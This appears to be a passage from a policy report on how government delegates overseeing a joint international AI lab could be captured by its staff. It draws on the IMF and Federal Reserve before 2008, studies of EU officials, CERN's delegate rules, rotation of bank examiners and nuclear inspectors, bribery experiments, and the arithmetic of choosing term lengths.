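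In a reply written for the Board's discussion in January 2011, IMF staff broadly accepted the recommendations but disputed the diagnosis. In their view, "groupthink" was "as much a description as an explanation". They said they had arguably considered contrary views, weighed them against the much larger body of mainstream evidence, and judged wrongly. Most financial experts had made the same mistake, whatever their country or background. The few who saw the crisis coming were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, the sort of people the IMF already employed.

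The reply also blamed missing data, since national supervisors had resisted sharing what they knew about individual banks. The evaluators answered that staff had overlooked or misread much of the data they did have. They added that staff had praised some financial systems despite the gaps, and had warned about poorer countries for which they had even less data.

The point about outside experts is harder to answer, because if people who never depended on American officials were equally wrong, dependence is not needed to explain the error. It may still have contributed, since many outsiders also relied on those officials' assurances. Staff also warned that if the IMF followed the advice to stress risks more often, it would miss fewer crises but raise more false alarms, and members might stop listening.

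### Rival explanations and the Fed's own records

Golub and colleagues used the Fed's records to compare several explanations for its inaction. They counted words in the transcripts of its interest-rate committee from 2003 to 2007, which cover about 40 meetings and run to roughly 200 pages each. They also read several discussions closely and searched a database that grew by 1,200 to 1,500 Fed documents a year.

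Words about inflation usually appeared hundreds of times in a meeting, while terms for subprime mortgages and the complex products that banks built on them rarely came up until 2007. The Fed had also largely forgotten Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near-collapse in 1998 threatened many banks and led the Fed to arrange a rescue. One governor said at the time that the episode was important to study, but after a follow-up call that year, the committee mentioned it only twice through 2006. Just 12 of 14,253 Fed documents from 1998 to 2008 referred to it.

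These counts show that the Fed paid little attention to the danger, but almost any explanation would predict that. Golub and colleagues write in their introduction that they found no evidence of capture. In their conclusion, they claim only to have found no evidence of corruption, which public documents would be unlikely to reveal, and they consider cognitive capture "much more plausible". One of their counts gives some reason to doubt Buiter's charge. In four of the Fed's summaries of local business conditions, contacts in manufacturing, retail and similar trades appeared about seven times as often as contacts in finance. But those summaries would not record a private call between a senior official and a bank's chief executive.

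Some officials may have trusted markets before they ever oversaw a bank. If so, the views they held when appointed should predict their decisions, and contact with bankers should change little. Under cognitive capture, officials' views should shift after contact, towards those of the particular group they oversee. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed until 2006, told Congress in 2008 that he had an ideology and that free markets were the best way to organise economies.

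But Golub and colleagues think ideology alone is too simple an explanation. Greenspan warned in 2005 that the failure of a leading derivatives dealer could spread losses, and committee members often disagreed about housing. But they shared the working assumptions that the Fed should control inflation, rely on investors' self-interest to limit risk, and deal with the damage from a bubble after it bursts. The study does not compare officials' views before and after they joined the Fed, so it cannot establish where those assumptions came from.

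Officials who give in to political pressure still see the danger, so they should sound more worried in private than in public, while captured officials should sound equally calm in both. The IMF's confidential discussions largely matched its public statements, and as late as July 2007 its staff expected strong global growth. This favours capture, or at least sincere error, over pressure. It isn't conclusive, because representatives of member governments take part in the confidential discussions, so staff may have felt pressure there too.

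In interviews, many staff said they could only go so far in criticising the largest shareholders. One said, "you're owned by these governments". Some described final meetings with large countries as negotiations over wording, although those who worked on the United States reported no overt pressure. The evaluators concluded that politics was not a major cause, with the possible exception of self-censorship.

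The Fed's legal powers were limited. It could not supervise much of the lending outside ordinary banks, and a law passed in 2000 exempted many derivatives from regulation. Regulators who lack authority should ask for more and act firmly where they have it, but captured regulators would see no need to do either. Greenspan had belonged to the government group that recommended the derivatives exemption. The Fed also had some discretion over how it regulated banks, and its committee considered using it in June 2005 but largely dismissed the idea as undesirable or unnecessary.

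The American authorities refused a full IMF assessment of their financial sector throughout 2004–07, and the IMF had no power to make them accept one. The United Kingdom accepted a follow-up assessment in 2006, and IMF staff then described its banking system as one of the strongest among advanced economies. So more access to American banks might not have changed the staff's view of those banks.

Officials who are merely ignorant are likely to make mistakes in both directions, sometimes being too strict, and to change their minds when anyone supplies the missing facts. Captured officials are likely to favour the people they oversee and discount what outsiders tell them. Fed officials certainly lacked some information. In 1998 the governor Laurence Meyer complained that reporters knew more about Long-Term Capital Management than he did. At the IMF, frequent staff changes left teams struggling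 to learn about the countries they covered.

The two explanations overlap when officials get most of their information from the group they oversee. Mark Calabria, then at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in ProMarket that this was how the Fed came to share Wall Street's outlook. The New York Fed dealt heavily with a few banks known as primary dealers. If one of them was in trouble and asked for help, the Fed might conclude that many other banks needed it too. An official with no loyalty to the banks could make this mistake by treating an unrepresentative sample as the whole economy.

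If an institution's organisational routines are at fault, people will voice warnings but nobody will act on them, whether or not they would hurt the industry. If the overseers are captured, we would expect them to stop giving warnings that the industry would dislike, while other warnings still lead to action.

The Fed's transcripts contain plenty of warnings. At the June 2005 meeting, one economist said house prices might be 20% too high. Governor Susan Bies pointed out that risky mortgages were moving into securities outside the banks and said the Fed hadn't done "a sterling job" with such practices. By the end of the second day she was "not overly concerned" because banks had record profits and capital.

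Golub and colleagues attribute much of this to how the committee worked. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, so an objection rarely developed into an argument. Once, when Bies asked about the new mortgage markets, Greenspan's next words were "shall we break for coffee?" Members relied heavily on a staff forecast, and more than 60% of their references to it were supportive. In January 2006, 3 of the 51 pages in the forecast's main summary covered finance. Senior staff from the Fed's supervision division took part in only four of the committee's meetings between 1996 and 2007. As Golub and colleagues recount in VoxEU, the president of the Boston Fed suggested in March 2008 that inviting supervisors might help each side understand the other.

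Routines explain the Fed's transcripts better than capture does, because the committee heard the warnings and failed to pursue them. They are a weaker explanation for why the IMF treated Ireland and the United Kingdom differently, since the same unit followed the same procedures for both countries. Awe of British officials or fear of a powerful member could plausibly explain the difference, and a captured reviewer might feel both.

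All this evidence comes from institutions that failed. Supervisors elsewhere may have had equally close relations with banks and still done their jobs well, but nobody would have commissioned an inquiry into them. The crisis can therefore show how capture might work, but not how often close contact leads to it.

### What carries over to an AI lab

The IMF's Executive Board resembles the delegates to a joint AI lab more closely than the IMF's staff do, because its members represent governments and oversee the experts who write the reports. Several of them were not captured. In spring 2005 one director described the staff's favourable assessment as "the calm before the storm", and others called the IMF's forecasts too optimistic, but the IMF's public message hardly changed. Delegates who stay independent could fail in the same way if the lab can record their objections without acting on them.

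Like financial regulators, delegates to a joint AI lab would also depend on the people they oversee for data and respect their expertise. Before the crisis, more than a decade of stable growth had convinced many economists that severe recessions were avoidable. Delegates could become just as confident that severe accidents are avoidable after the lab releases several models without visible harm, even if the next model is much more capable.

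Delegates with votes in EFAI's planned assembly would have far more power than IMF staff, who could only advise, so the delegates could seldom blame inaction on weak legal powers. Their mistakes would also do more damage, because their votes would turn the lab staff's view directly into a decision. And they would have fewer comparisons to draw on, since a delegate may know only one lab from the inside, while IMF staff could compare Ireland with the United Kingdom.

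The largest difference between the banks and a public AI lab is motive. Banks wanted profit, and part of it came from risks that the public ended up paying for, whereas the staff of a public lab may sincerely share the delegates' stated aims. Baxter, a law professor and former bank executive, points out in *Understanding Regulatory Capture* that even in finance, regulators and banks were never completely divided. Large banks help to carry out monetary policy and finance the government, and some American regulators had the job of promoting the banks they supervised. He concludes that close relations are inevitable and partly useful, and become harmful when one group has disproportionate influence.

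When the lab's staff and the delegates share the same aims, the staff have no motive to weaken oversight deliberately, but the delegates also lose a reason to be suspicious. A bank supervisor who hears that a rule is too strict can ask how much the bank would earn without it. That question may not help a delegate who hears that a safety test is too strict, if nobody in the room stands to make money. The IMF's staff and the officials they reviewed both wanted stable economies, yet the staff still accepted the officials' mistaken view of the risks.

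## Choosing delegates and deciding whom they answer to

A government that shares a lab with other countries has limited influence over the lab's culture, but it alone chooses its delegates. That choice matters a great deal if delegates arrive with firm loyalties, and research on officials in EU institutions suggests that they often do.

### What officials bring with them

One would expect officials' loyalties to change at the European Commission, the EU's executive body, because its staff rules require them to serve the common European interest and take no instructions from any government. *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (Hooghe, 2005) uses surveys of the Commission's most senior permanent officials to examine whether working there had made them more pro-European. In the mid-1990s, 105 of 204 officials responded, and 93 of 230 did so in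 2001–02. Hooghe scored them on a seven-point scale, giving high scores to those who wanted European institutions rather than member states to hold the most power.

Each extra year in the Commission was associated with a rise of only 0.014 points. At that rate, an official who started out neutral would need 71 years to become mildly pro-European. An official's home country made much more difference. Officials from federal countries such as Germany and Belgium were more willing to share power than those from centralised ones such as France and Britain. Other things being equal, Hooghe estimates scores of about 3.8 for officials from the most centralised countries and 5.7 for those from the most federal. Service alone would take about 135 years to produce that gap.

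About a quarter of these officials mentioned the ideal of European integration as a reason for joining, while 39% mentioned building a career. Their views on sharing power seem to have come largely from growing up and working in their own countries. If the same is true of delegates, a ministry's choice of delegate will largely determine the loyalties that the delegate has at the end of the posting.

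The margin of error on the estimate for length of service runs from slightly below zero to about 0.04 points a year, so length of service may have had no effect. At the top of that range, the 71 years would fall to 24, which is still far longer than a delegate is likely to stay.

Background is also a poor guide to any one candidate, because all the factors in Hooghe's analysis together explained less than a quarter of the differences between officials. Jacques Delors, who led the Commission from 1985, deliberately put people who shared his European agenda into top posts, but officials appointed in his time were not significantly more pro-European than the rest. A ministry that tries to select delegates for independence of mind could have just as little success.

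Among the 78 officials who had joined before they were 30, each year of service was associated with a rise of 0.077 points, more than five times the overall figure. Hooghe's explanation is that new experiences have the most lasting effect on people who have few earlier ones to compare them with. By that reasoning, even a 55-year-old diplomat who has spent a career on other subjects could be impressionable about AI.

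Hooghe compared people who had served for different lengths of time, so she could not observe anyone's views changing. Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2018), in *Do International Institutions Matter?*, tried to solve this problem with two anonymous surveys of Commission officials from 2008 and 2014. They matched details such as age, nationality, education, department and year of entry to identify 165 people who had almost certainly answered both. Most had barely changed their minds about who should hold power in the EU. On a five-point scale, average support for the Commission's role rose by 0.16 in departments that kept their structure and fell by the same amount in departments that had been reorganised.

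Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the Commission shapes its officials' values and that upheaval interrupts this. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but it has a simpler possible explanation. Officials who resented a reorganisation may have thought less of the leaders who imposed it, whether or not the Commission had influenced them before. The surveys would also have missed any rapid change in officials' first months, since the average participant had served for about ten years.

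Delegates to a lab have more in common with the national officials who negotiate in the Council of the EU, where member governments meet. Beyers (2002), in *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe*, found that extensive contact with the European level did not lead these officials to take on a more European role, and that their experience at home had more influence. Beyers and Trondal (2004), who compared Belgian and Swedish officials in the Council's working groups, also argue that institutions at home do much to shape how officials see their role.

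Some research does find a change, and Murdoch and colleagues place Lewis's 2005 study in that group. The study combined interviews about the committee of ambassadors who prepare the Council's decisions with a case study of talks on an EU citizenship directive. The ambassadors kept their national identities but also developed a wider one, and they came to share principles about how to argue and decide. A delegate to a lab might similarly remain loyal to the home government but stop raising objections that colleagues consider out of bounds.

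Jeffrey Checkel's *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* distinguishes three ways officials can come to go along with a group. They may calculate that it will benefit them, play the role that others expect, or become convinced that the group is right. A delegate who is only playing a role at the lab can still report candidly to the ministry, but one who has become convinced may not see anything that needs reporting.

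These studies are about loyalty, meaning whom officials felt they served and who they thought should hold power. They did not test whether officials came to share a technical group's estimate of a risk. Few people grow up with opinions about how to test an AI model, as they do about their own government, so contact with staff could change a delegate's view of the risks much faster than their loyalties. Careful appointment is therefore likely to protect a delegate's aims better than their technical judgment.

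### Four kinds of delegate

A home government will probably choose among four kinds of candidate. The table describes what the government can reasonably expect from each, though individuals will differ.

| Delegate | Competence | Likely sympathies | Likely next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career diplomat | Negotiation and other governments' interests, but little technical knowledge | The home government, and good relations with other members | Another posting from the foreign ministry |
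| Civil servant from a technology ministry | Budgets, contracts and regulation, with some technical knowledge | The ministry's own projects, which may include the lab | Promotion in the same ministry |
| Academic scientist | Can follow and question technical arguments | Fellow researchers, open publication and funding for the field | A university post, perhaps with computing time from the lab, or a job at the lab |
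| Former AI lab employee | Knows how labs run tests and what they tend to leave out | The industry, or its critics | A return to the industry |

Diplomats have the least reason of any delegates to identify with the lab's staff, but they also depend most on the staff to explain the work. They tend to value agreement, so a diplomat might accept a weak compromise on a safety threshold because every other member has.

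A former lab employee is the most likely of the four to notice that nobody ran an important test. However, in the survey of Dutch financial supervisors, those who had spent longer in the industry identified with it more. Someone who left a lab in protest may be just as fixed in the opposite view. An interviewer should ask why the candidate left and whether they still own shares in the company.

The technology ministry may have persuaded the cabinet to pay for the lab, in which case bad news about the lab also reflects badly on the ministry. Its civil servants would then have something to defend, even though they look like the safest delegates because they have some technical knowledge and their careers depend on the government. An official from the interior ministry or a national AI safety institute would have less to defend. A sponsoring ministry that chooses the delegate alone may also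 pick an enthusiast without meaning to, and giving a second ministry a say would reduce that risk.

### How CERN pairs its delegates

A government that can send two delegates can choose one for technical knowledge and the other for distance from the staff. According to *Our Governance*, CERN's member states pair an official with a scientist. The current rules of procedure, in force since July 2023, don't require this. They don't specify delegates' backgrounds, and they let a state send only one delegate (CERN, 2023). Each state has a single vote, so a state's two delegates must settle any disagreement before casting it.

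When a scientist and an official work well together as delegates, the scientist can spot a technical weakness in a proposal and the official can ask who will bear the cost. But the official may defer to the scientist, just as a lone delegate might defer to staff, and the scientist may have much in common with the staff.

Costas Fountas, for example, is a physicist who held management roles in CMS, one of CERN's large experiments, and became Greece's scientific delegate in 2016. When the Council elected him its next President, he said his focus would be "to support the CERN Management and the experiments" so that they could complete a major upgrade (AlphaGalileo, *Professor Costas Fountas elected as next President of the CERN Council*). The Council re-elected him for 2026 (CERN, *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council*, 2025).

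His statement is unremarkable at a physics laboratory, where delegates and managers both want the machine to work. CERN's rules require the President to be impartial, but only in the sense of not acting in the interest of a member state, so the President can still be close to management. The overseers of an AI lab would need more distance from management, since managers might ask them to approve the release of a dangerous model.

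Chatham House, a British think tank, has suggested that CERN's governance could be a template for an AI laboratory. It argues that members from many countries and a mix of disciplines protect CERN from capture by special interests. This argument is persuasive if the threat comes from one company or government, which would have to win over many delegations, but less so if the threat is a belief that researchers everywhere share, because each country's scientific delegate may bring it with them.

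The main alternative is to send a political representative and give them expert advice. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a board of national political representatives rather than scientists, industry leaders or staff from European institutions. CFG argues that AI is already political, so a board that looked neutral would only allow influence behind the scenes. To keep the representatives from relying too heavily on the lab's staff, independent experts would advise them.

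At CERN, delegates can bring advisers to open sessions of the Council, but only one per country to restricted sessions. Advisers can attend closed sessions only if the President invites them, while the Director-General, who runs the laboratory, attends all three kinds. If an AI lab copied these rules, a political representative could have to make the most sensitive decisions with the lab's head in the room and no adviser.

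A pair of full delegates avoids this problem. The technical delegate need not be an AI researcher. Someone from computer security or aviation safety could question a test's design without depending on the lab's staff for future work, though they would need time to learn the subject.

### Pay, appraisal and recall

CERN bars its employees, and associates who receive money from it, from serving as delegates or advisers. A joint AI lab could adopt the same rule and extend it to benefits that matter more to researchers than a fee. A scientist whose university group depends on the lab's computing time has a reason to avoid annoying the lab's managers, even if the lab pays the scientist nothing.

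The IMF, by contrast, pays the executive directors who oversee it. They represent the countries that elect them but are also officers of the Fund, with duties to the institution as a whole. A director elected by several countries must cast all their votes as a block, even if those countries disagree. Directors serve two-year terms, during which the countries that elected them cannot dismiss them.

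This arrangement lets a director support a decision that helps the whole membership but is unpopular at home. It also makes it less clear whom the director answers to, because a director can respond to a complaint from either home or the Fund by citing what the other expects. In 2008, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office judged accountability to be one of the weakest aspects of the Fund's governance. Delegates to a joint lab would face a similar tension if its statutes required them to serve both their country and the lab. The statutes would need to specify which duty comes first when, for example, a delegate learns of a safety problem that the lab wants to keep confidential.

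Control over careers may matter more than the source of the salary. Hooghe also asked Commission officials whether the Commission should be free of national influence, for example in how it filled senior posts. In her 1996 data, career interests explained the answers far better than upbringing or time in the Commission, but this no longer held in 2002. One Danish director had hoped to reach the top rank, but the post reserved for Denmark went to a younger Dane with better political connections. Officials who see such promotions have good reason to stay on friendly terms with their national governments.

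A delegate who expects to return to a ministry will have a similar reason to please it. This helps to prevent capture by the lab's staff, but only if the ministry wants to hear bad news. It could show this by appraising delegates on the quality of their reports, including whether they keep the staff's claims separate from their own conclusions. It should not rely on the opinion of the lab's managers, who will prefer someone easy to work with. CERN asks in its rules that everyone at Council sessions contribute to a "constructive climate". That is a sensible request, but using it to judge performance would count against a delegate who held up a decision for a good reason.

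At CERN, a member state can recall a delegate by notifying the Council's secretary that it has withdrawn their credentials, and the rules do not require it to give a reason. This lets a government quickly remove a captured delegate, but it also lets a minister who has staked their reputation on the lab quickly remove one who keeps reporting problems. Requiring written reasons, with a copy to a parliamentary committee, would preserve the power of recall but make it harder to abuse.

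### Instructed and free votes

A committee meets shortly before each round of CERN Council meetings to prepare the United Kingdom's delegates. It discusses the likely agenda and agrees "the UK line" where it can, according to UKRI's *UK Committee on CERN (UKCC)* (2024). Of its 23 listed members, including the secretary, six came from government departments, eight from universities and nine from the public bodies that fund research. Particle physicists therefore help write the delegates' instructions as well as carry them out.

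That may suit a physics laboratory, but at an AI lab it would let the researchers' outlook reach the delegate through the home government. A government could reduce this risk by including people who would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake, such as officials responsible for cybersecurity or public health.

Instructions limit the harm a captured delegate can do, because the delegate cannot vote for something their government has ruled out. They also stop a delegate from acting on new evidence. Suppose a ministry tells its delegate to vote for releasing a model, and two days before the meeting an outside team gets the model to explain how to disable a power grid. A strictly instructed delegate would have to vote for release anyway unless they could reach someone with the authority to change the instruction.

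Timing makes this more likely. CERN normally makes Council documents available 14 days before a session, and member states can propose amendments until 48 hours before it. A government that waits for the documents has at most two weeks to write its instructions, and the proposal may still change after that.

A government can make its instructions conditional, so that the delegate votes for release only if specified tests have been passed and no outside team has reported a serious failure. It can also give the delegate standing permission to ask for more time. Under CERN's rules, any member state can move to postpone an item. The motion goes to a vote if a second state supports it, and a simple majority decides.

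A government could also instruct its delegate on values and leave the facts to the delegate. The government would decide how much risk the public should bear and how much a delay would matter, and the delegate would judge whether the evidence met that standard. This division fails when a question involves both facts and values, such as when staff argue that a failed test was unrealistic. Accepting their argument looks like a factual judgment, but it can also lower the safety standard. Any freedom to respond to evidence therefore leaves some room for capture, but a delegate without that freedom could only relay the government's instructions and could not oversee the lab.

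Tight instructions can also turn oversight into a contest for national advantage. CFG warns that member countries with a large say over which programmes to fund might favour projects that help their own industries. Even inside the Commission, a long-serving official told Hooghe that some colleagues were almost unashamed of pursuing national interests: "they go straight for it and make it no secret". A delegate under tight instructions might oppose a safety delay to protect a supplier at home, or demand one to hurt a rival country's company.

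This delegate may argue with the staff at every meeting and so appear independent. To tell such a delegate from an independent one, the home government and the other members need to know the reasons behind a vote as well as the vote itself. CERN's minutes record how each state voted unless the ballot is secret, but the minutes of closed sessions normally record only the conclusions. An AI lab could require each delegation to give a short written reason for its vote on a release, even if the reason had to stay confidential.

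### When a delegate wants to work at the lab

A delegate can also move to the organisation they oversee. Mark Thomson, a particle physicist who had earlier worked at CERN for six years, became a British delegate to its Council in 2018. In April 2024, the UK government nominated him to lead the laboratory (UK government, *UK backing leading physicist Professor Mark Thomson to lead CERN*, 2024). In August 2024, UKRI still listed him as chair of the committee that briefs the British delegates. He became Director-General in January 2026 (CERN, *Mark Thomson*).

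None of this suggests that Thomson acted improperly. His candidacy was public, and years on the Council help qualify someone to run CERN. But delegates who hope to lead a laboratory need the goodwill of the other members, and perhaps of its staff. That could discourage them from asking awkward questions long before they announce a candidacy.

CERN's rules of procedure bar anyone from being a delegate and a paid member of its personnel at the same time, but set no waiting period between the two roles. Its general approach to conflicts of interest depends on disclosure. CERN's *Guidelines for disclosure of conflict of interest* point out that the person concerned is often the only one who knows about a conflict, and so has a responsibility to report it. Disclosure can work for a job offer, which a delegate can hardly fail to notice, but not for a shared outlook that the delegate has never recognised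 as a conflict.

A sensible minimum for an AI lab would be to require delegates to report any discussion of a job with the lab as soon as it starts, and then to withdraw from decisions about the lab. A waiting period of a year or more between the posting and any such job would also make delegates less tempted to please the staff in the hope of being hired. The rule would have to cover the lab's private partners, or a delegate could instead join a company that supplies its chips.

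Such a rule is hardest on academic scientists and former lab employees, who may have few other places to use their skills. If it deters the best of them, the government will end up with delegates who are easier to keep independent but less able to challenge the lab's staff. The government could partly offset this by guaranteeing returning delegates a job at home, for example in a national AI safety institute, where their knowledge of the lab would be useful.

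## How long delegates serve and how close to the staff they work

When a delegate goes home, the replacement has to learn about the lab almost from the beginning. Many oversight bodies accept this loss of knowledge and use rotation, replacing or reassigning overseers after a fixed period. Rotation keeps overseers from growing too close to the people they oversee, and it brings in someone who has not yet learned to treat certain problems as normal. The newcomer may notice what the predecessor left out of the files, and a delegate who knows that a successor will read them has a reason to leave out less.

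The main drawback of rotation is that new delegates know less about the lab. They don't know which tests it has dropped or which engineers will answer candidly, so they have to ask the staff. Rotation therefore weakens capture through personal relationships, but it can make delegates easier to capture by leaving them dependent on staff for information. It also removes independent delegates as well as captured ones. If managers know when a difficult delegate will leave, they can hold back a contentious proposal until then.

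### Rotation of bank examiners

American bank regulators use rotation partly to prevent capture. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the rotation rules at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, where about 720 examiners oversaw 20 of the country's largest banks in 2018. The examiner in charge of each bank had to move to a different bank every five years, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). The team leads below them had to change positions every ten years but could stay at the same bank. A team lead could therefore follow the rule and still spend 20 years at one bank, for example ten leading the work on credit risk and ten on asset management. The policy covered only 23.2% of employees in the large-bank unit, because the others worked under a union agreement that did not include it.

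The OCC also made it hard for a new examiner to find a predecessor's omissions. It told teams to delete drafts of key documents, so a successor could not see whether an earlier draft had been harsher than the final conclusions. It did not require teams to record the internal discussions or conversations with bankers that led to important decisions. GAO recommended keeping the drafts. The OCC disagreed, arguing that they served little purpose and that several layers of review already controlled the risk of capture. A joint AI lab's members could at least keep the drafts and notes behind decisions about releases and safety thresholds. If a delegate accepted that a failed test was unrealistic, the successor could ask whether the staff ever ran a better one.

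When OCC examiners left to work for a bank they had recently examined, an examiner assigned to another bank was supposed to check their work for judgments that unduly favoured their new employer. One of the 16 such reviews from 2015 to 2017 noted a possible ethics violation. A home government could order a similar review whenever a delegate leaves, whatever the delegate's next job.

The regional Federal Reserve Banks that supervise the largest banks also rotate the managers of their supervisory teams every five years to give each bank "fresh eyes", according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017). They also get a second view from staff across the Federal Reserve, who examine a single issue, such as whether banks hold enough capital, at several banks at once. These examiners can see when one bank's explanation differs from the other banks', and the permanent team keeps its knowledge of the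 bank.

Officials disagree about who needs to rotate. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rotates its examiners in charge but not the case managers who coordinate the supervision of large banks from regional offices. In 2024, GAO reported that examiners at two banks had described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with banks that may have been inappropriate. The FDIC replied that case managers were a defence against captured examiners and visited banks only for occasional meetings. GAO recommended rotating case managers only for the largest and most complex banks, and the recommendation was still open in June 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). An official who handles the lab's affairs at a home ministry has a similar job, and could also grow close to the lab's managers without working at the lab.

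GAO's reviews are good evidence of what the rules were and where they had gaps, but they do not establish that rotation works. GAO interviewed staff and compared the agencies' policies with federal standards and academic advice, but it did not check whether examiners who had rotated made different decisions from those who had stayed.

### Nuclear inspectors and diplomats

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants and limits how long they can stay at each. In 1997 the limit was five years. NRC (1997) reported that residents had less experience on average than in the past, that more had left in each of the previous four years, and that it could not train replacements fast enough. The limit later rose to seven years. In September 2025 the commissioners raised it to ten because the posts were still hard to fill, according to NRC's *Staff Requirements*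 (2025).

The limit has doubled since 1997. A shortage of inspectors prompted the latest increase, not evidence that they stay objective for ten years. The commissioners asked for a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention. That assessment will not show whether longer-serving inspectors are more lenient unless its scope is widened.

The NRC supplements the limit with other measures. It discourages residents from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with those employees, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022). Its current manual (NRC, 2026) requires each resident to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site "to enhance objectivity", and normally allows about three months for the outgoing and incoming residents to overlap. The week elsewhere is a small commitment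 and might remind a resident that other plants handle the same problem differently.

The NRC loses less knowledge by rotating inspectors than a joint AI lab would by rotating delegates. Under NRC rules from the time of the seven-year limit, resident inspectors could work at any number of plants for as long as they performed acceptably. An inspector who moved lost local knowledge but could still use most of their training. A delegate would have no second joint lab to move to, but a home government could keep some of the expertise by having returning delegates review their successors' reports.

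The US State Department applied the idea to diplomats in the mid-1970s. Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, thought many of them had become too attached to the regions they specialised in, and the department moved diplomats to other parts of the world under a programme known as GLOP. Such a move separates a diplomat from the friends and loyalties of one region, but a Latin America specialist sent to Asia also has much less use for fluent Spanish and 15 years of political contacts. A government would make the same trade-off if it replaced its AI specialist with a capable official from the fisheries ministry.

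### An experiment on rotation and bribery

The best-known experiment on rotation is about bribery. The German federal government had decided to rotate officials in posts at risk of corruption, and *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea on students at the University of Bonn. One student in each pair played a firm and the other a public official, although the instructions described the game in neutral terms.

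In each of 30 rounds, the firm could offer the official up to nine talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer cost two talers, and an official who accepted received three times the amount offered. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave each player 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 and took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

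Suppose the firm pays a bribe of six talers, so the official receives 18. If the official makes the corrupt decision, both players end the round with 48 talers, 12 more than without the bribe. But the official could keep the bribe, decide honestly and end with 54, so the firm has to trust the official to return the favour. That is easier when the two will meet again, because an official who doesn't return it is likely to lose later bribes.

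Some students kept the same partner throughout, while others got a randomly chosen partner each round. Firms with a fixed partner offered 2.93 talers on average, and those with changing partners offered 1.65, or 43.7% less. Changing partners also reduced harmful decisions caused by bribery by two thirds.

These effects are large, but Abbink warned that the experiment could not predict their size in a real administration. Few offices could give a firm a different, anonymous official every time. The comparison is also small, with 18 fixed pairs and nine separate groups of changing partners. The fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment with the same game, so Abbink did not randomly assign students to the two conditions.

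*Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment on rotation, in which officials who took a bribe were committed to returning the favour. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. U4's review of rotation in customs services, *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, found that support for the practice came almost entirely from economic models and laboratory experiments.

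Findings on rotation and bribery may not apply to cognitive capture, because it doesn't depend on a particular relationship. A firm that bribes an official has to build trust with a stranger when that official moves, but lab staff only have to give a new delegate the same briefings. The new delegate may reach the same conclusions from the same charts, even if the staff want nothing in return. The old delegate also takes those conclusions home, perhaps to a more senior post in the ministry.

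Rotation would probably work best against the part of capture that resembles an exchange of favors. A delegate might avoid asking a research director awkward questions because the director has always been helpful and the delegate expects more help next year. A new delegate would not owe the director anything. Rotation should have less effect on an outlook that everyone at the lab shares, because new delegates will encounter it in everyone they work with there.

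### Whether overseers become more lenient over time

The most direct evidence on length of service would come from following the same overseers for years, but some of the nearest evidence is about restaurant inspectors. In *A Tale of Repetition* (2018), Jin and Lee found that Florida inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported more violations than those who had visited it before. The difference was greater when the previous inspector had made more visits. A change of inspector brought more problems to light, perhaps because familiarity makes inspectors lenient. But inspectors also have different priorities, so a restaurant may have fixed everything the old inspector cared about and neglected what the new one looks for.

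Research on company auditors is less encouraging. In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's audit must step down from that role after five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), found no evidence on average that audit quality declined during a partner's term, and little sign that it improved when a new partner took over. Audit firms seem to have worked to limit disruption at the handover, which may have masked both the costs and the benefits of rotation. Five years may also be too short for a decline to appear, so the result does not show that a 15-year term would be safe.

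Studies of financial overseers also give mixed results. Accountants at the American securities regulator became less biased towards their former firms as they gained experience there, while the Dutch survey gave conflicting evidence on whether longer-serving supervisors identified more with the financial sector. These findings do not establish a length of service after which a delegate becomes unreliable. Governments still have to choose a term, and simple arithmetic helps to show what the choice depends on.

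### Choosing the length of a term

If a delegate needs one year to become competent, the seat has a competent delegate for half of a two-year term, two thirds of a three-year term and four fifths of a five-year term. The table also gives the figures if learning takes 18 months, or if it takes a year but the new delegate arrives three months before the old one leaves.

| Length of term | One year to learn | 18 months to learn | One year to learn, with a three-month overlap |
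|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 3 years | 67% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 years | 75% | 63% | 81% |
| 5 years | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| 10 years | 90% | 85% | 93% |

If a delegate takes a year to learn the job, lengthening the term from two years to three raises the share of the term left after learning from 50% to 67%. Going from five years to ten raises it only from 80% to 90%, and gives relationships with staff twice as long to form. Two-year terms look especially poor for a highly technical job, since a delegate who needs 18 months to learn it would have only six months left.

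These figures count a captured delegate as competent. If delegates take one year to learn the job and start to lose their independence after four, a four-year term gives the home government a delegate who is both competent and independent 75% of the time. A five-year term gives it 60% and a seven-year term only 43%, because all the added time comes after independence has begun to fade. If delegates started to lose their independence after two years, the best choice would be a two-year term, and even that would provide a competent, independent delegate only half the time. The right length depends heavily on how fast capture sets in, which nobody has measured for delegates.

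Two delegates with staggered terms make the choice easier. If each serves four years and they start two years apart, one of them always has at least two years' experience. The government then has two competent delegates half the time and one the other half, whereas a single delegate on a four-year term would leave it with none for a quarter of the time.

This arrangement costs about twice as much, and it fails if the experienced delegate resigns soon after the other arrives. It also works less well if the two have different jobs, since an experienced official, for example, cannot fully replace a scientist who is still learning. The experienced delegate may pass on the staff's outlook along with useful knowledge. To limit this, the newcomer could read the files and send the home government a first assessment before hearing the colleague's opinions.

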